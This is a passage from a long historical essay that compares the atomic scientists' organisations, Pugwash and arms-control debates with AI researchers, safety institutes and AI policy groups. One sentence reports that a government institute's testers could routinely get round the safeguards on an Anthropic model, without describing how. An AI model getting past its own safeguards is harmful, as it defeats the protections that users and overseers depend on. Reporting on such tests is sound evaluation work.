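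On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. But Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so it may have decided this independently.

PSAC's secret reports at least went to the president, who could act on them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. That would let elected officials examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as Congress kept it secret.

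### Government AI institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Their scientists are government employees with no stake in the companies' success, which makes them the nearest equivalent to PSAC's members. Their access to companies' models has depended mainly on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test important models before release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company and published the results. The British team reported that it could routinely get round the safeguards on Anthropic's model, but neither institute had the power to stop a release.

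No law protected either institute when it began, and both soon changed with their governments' priorities. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Both continued to test models for dangerous abilities. Still, the American institute was as poorly protected as PSAC had been from a president who wanted different advice.

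The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office legal powers, in force since August 2026, to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines. The office's access no longer depends on a company's goodwill, but it still needs people who can interpret what it obtains. METR provides it with technical assistance and is also a partner of the British institute, so governments are drawing on some of the same experts as the companies. Such experts are hard to recruit because an AI researcher who joins a government institute may have to give up shares worth millions, whereas a physicist could serve on PSAC part-time and keep a university salary.

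## Organisations and treaties that followed

Nixon got rid of PSAC by accepting its members' resignations. He had no such power over organisations that scientists ran themselves, but those organisations had to keep finding members and money. Lasting organisation is the final proposed condition for influence. The atomic scientists had in effect lost the fight for international control by the end of 1946, so the test of this condition is whether the groups that outlived the defeat later won something that scientists would not have won without them.

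### The Federation after 1947

The Federation barely survived. In the table, the 1948 membership figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' official history, and the 1958 figure from its *FAS in the 1960s*, a memoir by the group's former general counsel. The 1970 figures come from its *Revitalizing and Leading FAS*. The Federation of American Scientists (1972) reprinted the 1971 figures in a recruiting letter. Briggle's entry *Federation of American Scientists* covers 2004, and the last two rows come from tax filings on ProPublica's page of the same name.

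| Year | Members | Yearly budget or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Nearly 2,500 | |
| 1958 | About 2,000 | |
| 1970 | 1,000 | $7,000 |
| 1971 | About 1,500 | $40,000 |
| 2004 | More than 2,000 | $3 million |
| 2015 | | $1.1 million |
| 2024 | | $29.4 million |

In the 1950s the Federation had about 30 local chapters. Volunteers wrote a newsletter on fallout, loyalty oaths and passport refusals, and for several years they assembled it on the general counsel's dining table. Many physicists became government advisers instead, and by 1970 only two chapters remained.

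That year Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who had worked on arms control since the early 1960s, took over as the Federation's only staff member. Critics said the Federation was just "Jeremy and a telephone", and Stone later agreed that he spent much of his time recruiting eminent people to sign petitions and testimony. Several had recently worked in government. York, who became the Federation's chairman, had run research at the Pentagon, and Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser. In May 1971 four experts argued in a Federation report that the Pentagon had exaggerated Soviet progress in military research. According to the Federation, the report led to a Senate inquiry. The Federation was free to lobby because it had never sought a tax exemption.

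The Vietnam War probably contributed more to the revival than the Federation's endurance did, because the war had turned experienced advisers into critics. Stone might have recruited the same people under a new name. The old name did help with publicity, since a Washington newsletter compared the Federation's 1971 work to the struggle over the AEC.

Briggle reports that membership grew by 450 per cent between 1970 and 1974, which would mean about 5,500 members if Stone's starting figure is right. The growth did not last, and in 2004 members' dues brought in $125,000, about 4 per cent of the budget. Most of the rest came from foundations and government grants. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1995), the leadership had already asked for capital gifts so that it could keep its staff between grants and choose subjects that foundations were not yet ready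 to fund. The Federation still has the name and founding story of the 1945 movement, but it is now a professional think tank.

### Pugwash, the Council and the Union

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Russell and Rotblat brought 22 scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War to Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash Conferences gave American scientists a way to argue with Soviet colleagues, which they had lacked in 1946 and the Federation could not provide. Rani writes in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that scientists from the two sides had almost no other opportunity for such conversations. Participants were supposed to speak only for themselves, but the Soviet government controlled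 who could attend, watched its delegates and hoped to use the meetings for propaganda.

*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits Pugwash with vital background work for the 1963 test ban, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Szilard wanted scientists to influence elections, so in 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World. It asked supporters to pledge a share of their income and directed the money to Senate candidates who favoured arms control. It concentrated on small states, where campaigns were cheap and a senator had the same vote as one from a large state. That year it backed George McGovern, who won in South Dakota by 597 votes. The Council's money may well have decided the election, but so may many other factors.

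The Union of Concerned Scientists began at MIT in 1969 and was the Federation's Boston chapter until Stone closed the chapters. It combined technical studies with a mass membership that included non-scientists. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), it has more than 100,000 members and a budget of around $50 million, and nearly 87 per cent of its donations come from individuals. It therefore depends much less on foundations than the Federation did in 2004.

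### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the achievement these groups claim most often. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a launch site for long-range missiles, so neither country could defend its whole territory. A 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site each.

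American scientists had two arguments for such a limit. The first was that a country facing a new defence would build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, because this was the simplest and cheapest response. The second was that in a crisis, defences would give each country a reason to strike first. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles and enough interceptors to stop 200. Neither could block a full attack, but if one struck first and destroyed 800 of the other's missiles, its interceptors might stop the remaining 200.

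This idea seemed strange to anyone who thought of defence as harmless. In January 1964 Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, presented it at a Pugwash meeting in India. Rani reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. Later that year he was somewhat more receptive, and two Americans who knew him credited informal meetings in between. A smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of Pugwash in 1964 and continued the discussion. At a Pugwash conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, which caught the attention of the leadership in Moscow.

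Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in Russian archives, has made the fullest case that these conversations changed Soviet policy. He concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that foreign activists and scientists were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Soviet scientists competed with fewer groups for their leaders' attention than American scientists did. The Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the small commission that decided on arms control.

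Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a September 1972 draft report from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, that credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a similar account in a 1983 letter to the Federation from a committee of Soviet scientists. The letter recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and would feed the arms race. Millionshchikov and the committee both had reason to give generous credit, since he was reporting on his own organisation's work and the committee wanted American help against Reagan's Star Wars programme.

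In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued that a small community of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, that the Kennedy administration adopted it, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Some members of that community later held high office. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon, had attended a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control with Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty, a former chairman of the Federation. Adler's account helps to explain why the United States had a treaty to propose, and Evangelista's helps to explain why the Soviet Union was willing to sign it.

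The evidence is weakest on whether Soviet scientists took the argument to Soviet leaders. Rani finds very limited evidence that they appealed to the leaders directly, though few records of such advice are available. At a summit in June 1967, more than three years after the meeting in India, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin still insisted to Johnson and McNamara that defensive weapons were not the problem. Leaders could also hear the argument from other people, including McNamara, who made it to Kosygin in person. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who did not attend Pugwash, urged the leadership that summer to accept a joint halt to missile defences.

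### Cost, technical failure and superpower interest

Soviet leaders had several reasons to sign the treaty that were unrelated to stability in a crisis. The arms race was a heavier burden on their smaller economy. By 1969 they had roughly as many long-range missiles as the United States, so a treaty would confirm them as equals. Brezhnev also wanted an agreement to improve relations. Finally, they had reason to fear that an American missile defence system would work better than theirs. Nixon's officials therefore argued that Safeguard was useful in the negotiations. If they were right, part of the credit for the treaty belongs to a programme that Bethe and York had tried to stop.

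Technical failure may be the best rival explanation. The Soviet Union had been building interceptors around Moscow since 1962, with disappointing results. If its leaders had concluded that defence would not work, they gave up almost nothing by signing. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they still had some hope for the technology. They would then have needed another reason to abandon it, and the scientists' argument could have been that reason.

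If those odds are right, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is below one half, because the leaders might have learned the same argument from McNamara. Rani thinks Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose such strict limits, but not for a treaty. That seems about right, though it may slightly overstate Pugwash's influence. The scientists were most likely to succeed when leaders already had other reasons to agree.

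The treaty did less to slow the arms race than its supporters had hoped. The agreement signed alongside it only froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and both countries kept adding warheads. Gronlund writes that this agreement reduced each side to 6,000 offensive weapons, but that limit came in a treaty of 1991. Rani thinks that missile defence was too unpromising in 1972 for the ban to have prevented much, and that the treaty mattered mainly because it made later negotiations easier.

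The treaty is much better evidence for the value of a lasting organisation in Pugwash's case than in the Federation's. Pugwash had been meeting for nearly seven years before Gell-Mann and Ruina presented their paper, so some Soviet scientists already knew the Americans and would hear them out more than once. The Federation was close to collapse during the same period. It has since called Stone a major instigator of the treaty, but by its own account he did much of his work on the subject before he ran the organisation.

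The Federation made more use of such contacts in the 1980s. It worked with the Soviet committee that had written to it in 1983, whose leaders advised Moscow to answer Star Wars with cheap countermeasures instead of copying it. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone argued that cuts in offensive weapons would remove American political support for the programme. The Soviet government had been demanding limits on Star Wars before it would agree to such cuts, but it eventually dropped that condition, as Sakharov and others had also urged.

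### The American withdrawal in 2002

In April 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a study showing how an attacker could defeat a planned American missile defence even if every part worked perfectly. Five months later Clinton put off deployment, citing countermeasures among other reasons. George W. Bush wanted to go ahead, and in December 2001 he gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ended in June 2002. The scientists' organisations had lasted and were better funded than in 1972, but the treaty let either country leave, and the organisations could not stop a president determined to do so.

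Russia responded the next day by abandoning a treaty on multiple warheads. Both countries went on reducing their arsenals for years, so the arms race the scientists had predicted did not follow at once. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get round American defences and said they were a response to the withdrawal. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

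### Organisations formed around AI risk

People worried about AI have much more money than the atomic scientists had. Einstein's committee hoped to raise $1 million in 1946, or about $16 million in today's money. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million from one donor, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. The institute now has more than 35 full-time staff. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an opposing network of political committees that support candidates who favour rapid AI development. The network started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Szilard's Council relied on individual supporters, whereas Anthropic is a company that the resulting laws would regulate.

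AI researchers are weakest in membership. Nearly all the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the Federation in 1945, but AI researchers seem to have no comparable body with dues, elected officers and a lobbying office. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, is open to everyone. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has said its protests are often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

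Transformer reports a disagreement over whether such groups should grow by allying with people who object to AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs or data centres. Cathy Rogers, a researcher on social movements, thinks a varied coalition can work if its members share one goal, as climate campaigners do. The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to end up making crude demands and embarrassing more moderate organisations. The atomic scientists largely avoided this problem because physicists controlled the message, though they then struggled to keep the public's attention.

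Employees have organised over military work more than over catastrophic risk. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and that spring some staff at Google DeepMind in London sought to join a union, partly over military sales. A standing organisation might not have stopped Google from dropping the promise, but it would have made it harder to do so quietly.

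The International AI Safety Report is the most official of the new institutions. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Unlike Einstein's committee, it keeps evidence separate from politics, but governments can welcome the report without acting on it.

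The Federation has returned to the subject of dangerous technology with a $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, awarded in 2024 for an 18-month project (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). Adjusted for inflation, the grant is nearly five times the Federation's whole budget in 1971. In February 2026 the Federation brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that policymakers often did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers knew too little about how nuclear forces operate. The Federation also listed its own policy options, which it did not ask the participants to endorse. It favoured modest steps, such as reporting incidents and limiting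 AI's role in launch decisions, and warned against assuming that an AI equivalent of the nuclear treaties would be easy to create. The project ended in May with a report and a gala, where the Federation gave awards to two senators, a young campaigner and the head of an AI industry body (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The Federation now mostly brings other experts together, whereas Higinbotham's lobbyists spoke for the scientists who had built the bomb.

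### Links between American and Chinese researchers

The nearest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have taken part. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed limits for all AI systems, including a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. They also referred to the scientific contacts of the Cold War.

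American and Chinese researchers started with far more contact with each other than the physicists of 1957 had. Many have studied in the same departments, written papers together or worked for the same companies. Evangelista points out that this also makes meetings between them less special. Soviet leaders followed Pugwash closely partly because they had so few other sources of this kind. Verification may also be harder for AI researchers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but that no test of an AI system yet gives an answer all experts would accept.

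Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and many AI researchers do not expect to have that long. They would need Chinese colleagues who can reach China's leaders quickly, and Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet scientists had. Xi Jinping sent Yao a letter of praise in 2024, which is some evidence of access, but there is no public record of what Yao has told him about the dangers of AI.

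## Historians' competing assessments

The atomic scientists' advocacy continued through the Federation and Pugwash after the defeat of 1946, so historians have to choose where to end the story. An account that stops in 1947, just after civilians took over the atomic programme, will be happier than one that continues to the Oppenheimer hearing or the missile age. Alice Kimball Smith, Donald Strickland, Paul Boyer, Jessica Wang, Lawrence Wittner and Benjamin Wilson, who have written some of the fullest assessments, cover different periods and disagree about what the scientists should have been trying to achieve.

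| Author and main work | Period | Main sources | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) | 1945–47 | The scientists' papers and memories | Civilian and international control |
| Strickland, *Scientists in Politics* (1968) | 1945–46 | The movement's papers | Competence at politics |
| Boyer, *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) | 1945–50 | Magazines, broadcasts, sermons, fiction and polls | A public that resisted the arms race |
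| Wang, *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) | 1945 to the early 1950s | FBI files and scientific societies' records | A lasting, independent say in policy |
| Wittner, *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003) | 1945 to about 2000 | Peace groups' papers and government records from many countries | Governments held back from building, testing and using weapons |
| Wilson, *Strange Stability* (2025) | Mainly the late 1950s onwards | Advisers' letters and consulting records | Disarmament |

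### Smith and Strickland

Smith knew many of the people she wrote about. She spent the war at Los Alamos, where her husband was a senior metallurgist, and later worked for the *Bulletin*, according to the author's note in her *The First to Oppose*. She judged the scientists mainly by their own aims. On that basis, they did well on civilian control and public education but failed at international control, where almost anyone would have failed. Her closeness to the movement probably made her kinder to it, but less sympathetic writers have also relied on the letters and memories she collected. They mostly agree with her about what happened but differ over how much credit the scientists deserve.

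Strickland, a political scientist, covered an even shorter period and was more critical, treating the scientists as political amateurs. Much of the evidence supports him. The scientists had no bill of their own until McMahon wrote one, and they presented a political judgement about world order as a "fact" that all scientists accepted. But their inexperience also helped them, because members of Congress welcomed young physicists who plainly weren't career lobbyists. Inexperience explains the failure of international control well only if professionals would have done better. Byrnes, a former senator, and Baruch, who had advised presidents since the First World War, got no further with Stalin.

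### Boyer and Wang

Boyer started his research in 1980, when few historians were interested in the bomb's effect on American culture. By 1982 he was giving speeches for the nuclear freeze, a popular campaign to stop both superpowers from testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. He was studying an earlier period of nuclear fear while taking part in a new one, which may be why he worried so much about the effects of fear. His main charge against the scientists is that they frightened the public into supporting a bigger arsenal.

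Boyer ended his book at 1950 because he thought nearly every theme of later nuclear culture had appeared by then. This was sensible for a cultural history, but it meant the story closed with Truman approving the hydrogen bomb. If Boyer had continued to 1963, he would have ended with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which he credits largely to public fear.

Wang blames the defeat on anticommunism and on how the scientists responded to it. According to Physics World's summary of her account, the Federation won civilian control because it organised support in public and insisted on the experts' right to be heard, and scientists lost their influence when they turned to quiet negotiation. Wang also finds that practically every serious scientist rejected the idea of a simple "atomic secret", but influential politicians still believed in it and used it to justify the investigations.

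Looking at the same few years, Boyer thinks the public campaign did harm, while Wang thinks the harm came from abandoning it. Both could be partly right if the scientists were good at organising and bad at explaining what they wanted. But Wang must also assume that a public campaign could have survived the Cold War, and her reviewer takes her to imply this. The Condon affair casts doubt on that assumption, because strong public support from other scientists did not save Condon's career.

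Wang's verdict also depends on her account ending before Sputnik. A few years after the period she covers, the President's Science Advisory Committee quietly helped persuade Eisenhower to negotiate over nuclear tests. Its influence was significant but lasted only as long as presidents wanted its advice.

*Physics World*'s reviewer admired Wang's book but thought it passed over the important point that most American scientists were not just victims of the national security state. They also took its research money, and many worked to modernise its weapons.

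### Wittner and the protesters

Wittner's account is the most hopeful and the broadest. His three volumes follow peace movements around the world, with scientists as one group among many, and the first borrows the title *One World or None*. He argues that political leaders wanted more weapons and were sometimes ready to use them, but held back because protest made those choices politically risky.

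His best evidence is what officials said in private. In 1958, Eisenhower told Teller and other supporters of testing that hydrogen bombs were very powerful, but that world opinion had more power to make the United States follow certain policies. Eisenhower had no reason to flatter protesters in a closed meeting. Still, leaders sometimes blame public opinion for a choice they prefer anyway, and by then Eisenhower's own scientists were telling him that a test ban would favour the United States.

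The size of the arsenals is harder for Wittner to explain. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, despite large protests in the late 1950s and early 1980s. Protest seems to have restrained weapons testing, and perhaps the weapons' use, much more than their production.

Wittner and Boyer disagree more directly about the 1980s. Boyer writes that Reagan undercut the freeze campaign by proposing Star Wars, and that upheavals in Moscow then ended the arms race. Wittner thinks the protesters had a large part in ending it, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, took ideas from them. In a 2026 Physics Today article, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, three physicists who took part in the disarmament work of the 1980s and 1990s credit scientists on both sides. Gorbachev could have got the same idea from a Soviet physicist,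 a Western protester or his own worries about the economy, so the Soviet archives may never show which mattered most.

### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, takes up the subject that *Physics World*'s reviewer found missing in Wang. His book is mainly about later advisers, not the movement of 1945. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Worlds of Nuclear Age Knowledge and Expertise* dates the field he studies, arms control, to the end of the 1950s. The field's founders included some Manhattan Project veterans, but also economists, professional consultants and strategists from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the air force. Bethe belonged to both generations, but Garwin was a 17-year-old student when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Wilson's argument does not imply that Higinbotham or Urey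 was serving a weapons company in 1946.

The arms controllers' central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would strike first, even in a crisis. They usually proposed putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. According to the standard account, independent scientists and scholars discovered the idea of strategic stability by reasoning about war, then used it to restrain the Pentagon from inside.

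Wilson rejects both halves of that account in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*. American strategists argued for protected missiles before they began to talk about stability, he says, so the theory justified a policy they had already chosen. They also applied it inconsistently, often to support things they wanted for other reasons. Wilson argues that they were not independent either, because they represented what he calls powerful institutions of the national security state, including very successful weapons contractors, and those institutions' interests shaped their advice.

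He calls the advisers "R&D elites" because, in his view, they always wanted more research and development. They could oppose deploying a weapon and still support years of work on it. This suited laboratories well, because the research never had to end and nobody had to defend a finished weapon to voters.

The advisers called the alternative, disarmament, utopian because nobody could verify it, and dangerous because knowledge of the bomb would remain and the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson points out that this reasoning also suited the organisations they worked for. It did, but that doesn't make it wrong. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had made much the same point about cheating in 1946, while trying to hand the whole industry to the United Nations.

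Some evidence concerns the close connection between weapons work and ordinary science. The Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *Benjamin Wilson (Harvard University)* (2018), a notice for one of his lectures, describes a group of consultants, including the physicists Charles Townes and Nicolaas Bloembergen, who began studying lasers as anti-missile weapons in the early 1960s. Their work opened up a new field, nonlinear optics, which later brought Bloembergen a Nobel Prize. Such people already had reasons to favour more research, since they enjoyed it, it made their reputations, and the military was paying for it.

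Wilson also accuses the advisers of hiding their interests. Chapter titles in his *Strange stability* (2025) include "Concealing Conflicts" and "Performing Opposition". Publishers Weekly's review, *Strange Stability* (2025), called the book a "sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology" and repeated its quotation from an adviser who told a student protester in 1974, "I don’t think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society."

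Eisenhower had a similar worry. In the 1961 speech that made "military-industrial complex" famous, he also warned that policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". But York later recalled that when he asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind, Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who both promoted new weapons. Wilson extends the charge to people Eisenhower would have counted on the other side.

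Wilson's theory is difficult to test because it can explain almost any behaviour: an adviser's support for a weapon counts as serving the contractors, and opposition counts as a performance. His argument is most persuasive where it makes a definite prediction, that advisers would defend research even while giving up weapons. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests fits this prediction well, because the Clinton administration accompanied it with the promise of an expensive research programme for the weapons laboratories. The argument fits poorly with Kistiakowsky's break with the Pentagon over Vietnam, from which he gained nothing obvious.

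### Bethe and Garwin in 1968

Wilson's best-known example is Bethe and Garwin's *Scientific American* article against missile defence. In the usual version, government scientists saw that the system would not work and two of them bravely told the public. A 2000 newspaper article on Garwin's page at the Federation of American Scientists gives this version. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel added in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* that officials had publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they received on missile defence.

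Wilson's book *Strange Stability* gives a different account, which Nathan Matias, a researcher who studies technology's effects on society, retells in a blog post of the same title. According to Matias, Bethe and Garwin first sent the magazine a draft that supported the system, and the editors then gave them "assertive hand-holding" until the article opposed it. A later generation of scientists took the two physicists as a model of the independent expert, unaware that weapons makers had been paying both men at the time.

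Wilson repeated the charge in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 5 January 2026. According to the magazine's summary, he wrote that the two kept working privately on behalf of the policy they criticised. The magazine then published four replies. Von Hippel, who had worked with both men, defended their integrity in February. In March, Garwin's son Tom called Wilson's portrait of them "false and incoherent". Herbert Lin, a security scholar, also objected to Wilson's approach.

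The fourth critic was Barton Bernstein, co-author of the 1989 study of the hydrogen bomb decision. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, checked some of Wilson's documents and found several places where he thought Wilson had pushed them too far:

- In 1960 PSAC wrote that there "may be valid arguments" about an early missile-defence system. Wilson dropped the "may".
- Wilson has Bethe recommending $335 million for missile defence that year. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous, and thinks Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.
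- Wilson quoted a PSAC panel's 1965 report in favour of further design work, but left out its warning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage".
- Wilson admitted that it was hard to say why Bethe and Garwin accepted the editors' changes. He then concluded that they seemed to have calculated that they could become public opponents without ceasing to be insiders.

Bernstein's best evidence is a letter that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, shortly before the tied vote on Safeguard. Garwin attacked the system's cost and effectiveness, urged other scientists to speak out, and wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He would hardly have written that if he were trying to hide his work on missile defence, but he did not say who had paid him.

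The payments are the least certain part of the dispute. Bernstein doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. A summary of Aaserud's 1986 interview, *Richard Garwin*, lists consultancies with AVCO and Convair, which both did missile work, but gives no dates. Wilson is right about the conflict of interest if Garwin held them in the late 1960s, but has a much weaker case against him if they ended in the early 1950s. Garwin was evidently willing to discuss them with a historian later. Bethe's consulting is less in doubt, but Bernstein complains that Wilson assumes money shaped Bethe's opinions without demonstrating it.

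Outsiders can't easily check the drafts and letters because the government has closed Bethe's papers for national security reasons, so Bernstein wants Wilson to put his copies online. That request seems fair, and posting them would probably settle what the first draft supported.

The two historians agree on more than their tone suggests. Bernstein himself argues that the published article left room for a light missile defence, and that Garwin might have accepted a system redesigned to protect other targets. So Wilson is probably right that neither physicist opposed every form of missile defence, and that the legend oversimplified them. But he has not proved that they were insincere, since both could honestly oppose a particular system while helping to study a different one.

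Their opposition also did them harm. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, an obituary, von Hippel writes that Garwin's public criticism of the government was probably a significant reason for the end of PSAC. Garwin did keep his place in JASON.

### How one treaty can be a success and a failure

Historians could use documents to settle some of these disputes, such as when Garwin consulted for AVCO or what he first sent to *Scientific American*. Documents could at least narrow others, including whether the loyalty investigations destroyed the movement or finished off one that was already out of money and divided. But historians can't use documents to settle whether a scientist in 1960 should have aimed for fewer weapons or for none.

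Historians agree that the 1963 test ban treaty reduced fallout and left underground tests legal, but their verdicts on it depend on which goal they judge it by and what they compare it with.

| Goal | Compared with | Verdict on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Less fallout | Continued tests in the atmosphere | Success |
| Governments that respond to protest | Leaders left to themselves | Success |
| A public that goes on resisting the arms race | The protests before 1963 | Mostly failure |
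| An end to the development of new weapons | A ban on all tests | Failure |

Physicists tend to use the first comparison or something close to it. An American Physical Society article (1996) counts the treaty among the first attempts to slow the arms race. Wittner uses the second, and Wiesner's account supports him. Although Wiesner had every reason to credit insiders like himself, he gave most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty to Pauling and two protest groups, Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy.

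Boyer thinks the campaign against fallout helped to win the treaty and prepared the way for the environmental movement. But he called his essay on the following years "From Activism to Apathy". Once the tests moved underground, people had less to fear, although the arsenals kept growing. He later qualified his claim of apathy by pointing out that attention to nuclear war never disappeared, citing for instance popular books on Bible prophecy.

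The treaty failed by Wilson's standard, since the laboratories went on designing weapons and testing them underground. This criticism is fair if a complete ban was within reach, and it may have been, because the two sides were only a few inspections apart in early 1963. However, Kennedy would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and even the limited treaty required concessions to the Joint Chiefs. Full disarmament was much further off, and judging the treaty by that standard reflects the historian's hopes more than what the scientists could have won.

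Assessments of the Atomic Energy Act also differ partly because they use different points of comparison. Smith considers the act a victory compared with the May–Johnson bill, but someone who compares it with McMahon's first draft, or with the open science of the 1930s, sees a law that made secrecy permanent.

Sarah Bridger used another measure in her 2015 book on weapons research from the 1950s to the 1980s. According to *Scientists at War* (2016), a review of the book, she asked how the scientists themselves understood their political responsibility. An adviser who thought hard about the ethics of a weapon could rate well on that measure without affecting whether the government built it.

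### Wilson's argument applied to AI

Wilson told the *Harvard Gazette* that he had not written an advice book, and that it might take a future historian to understand today's arrangements, since many of those he uncovered had been secret. He has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites, alongside the missile companies. He advises people, himself included, to be clear about what they value, try to understand the forces they are serving, and accept responsibility for their own part.

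Matias suspects that "safety" and "alignment" are now used much as "stability" was, as technical-sounding words that insiders can define to suit themselves. He is wary of technologists who say that only more research on dangerous systems can protect people from them, and of whistleblowers who mildly criticise an industry while continuing to profit from it. He also wonders whether well-funded scientists who predict an AI apocalypse are trying to build something like the military-industrial complex, with the job security that goes with it.

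He also cites a review of Wilson's book by Michael Axel, a US Navy commander. Axel argued that governments rely heavily on experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons because they so rarely see the weapons used. They also have to rely on forecasts about an AI catastrophe, which nobody has seen. They need forecasts much less for AI in general, since people already use AI systems, and Matias wants independent evaluators to study those systems. He admits that this is also a financial argument, since people like him would do the evaluating.

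The comparison fits the frontier AI companies best. Anthropic's argument for having cautious developers at the frontier is close to what Wilson's advisers believed about weapons research. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to release, but keeps training a stronger one, is also practising development without deployment. That could be a sincere precaution that also serves the company's interests.

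The suspicion of self-interest applies poorly to researchers who want the research itself to stop. Wilson's advisers always asked for more development, whereas Hinton and Bengio want a ban on developing superintelligence. Such a ban would probably bring more money for safety research, so some suspicion remains, but it would also rule out the most lucrative work in their field. Matias offers no evidence about any particular researcher's motives. He more usefully suggests asking how people got their inside knowledge and who gains from what they say. That would be much easier if everyone who advised a government on AI had to publish their shares and consulting contracts.

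## How closely AI researchers' position resembles the atomic scientists'

Matias compares AI researchers with the weapons consultants of the 1960s, but most commentators compare them with the atomic scientists of 1945. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed.

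Used to predict what AI researchers' warnings will achieve, the comparison has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe resemble the atomic scientists in certain respects.
2. Those respects explain what the atomic scientists won and lost.
3. AI researchers can therefore expect similar wins and losses.

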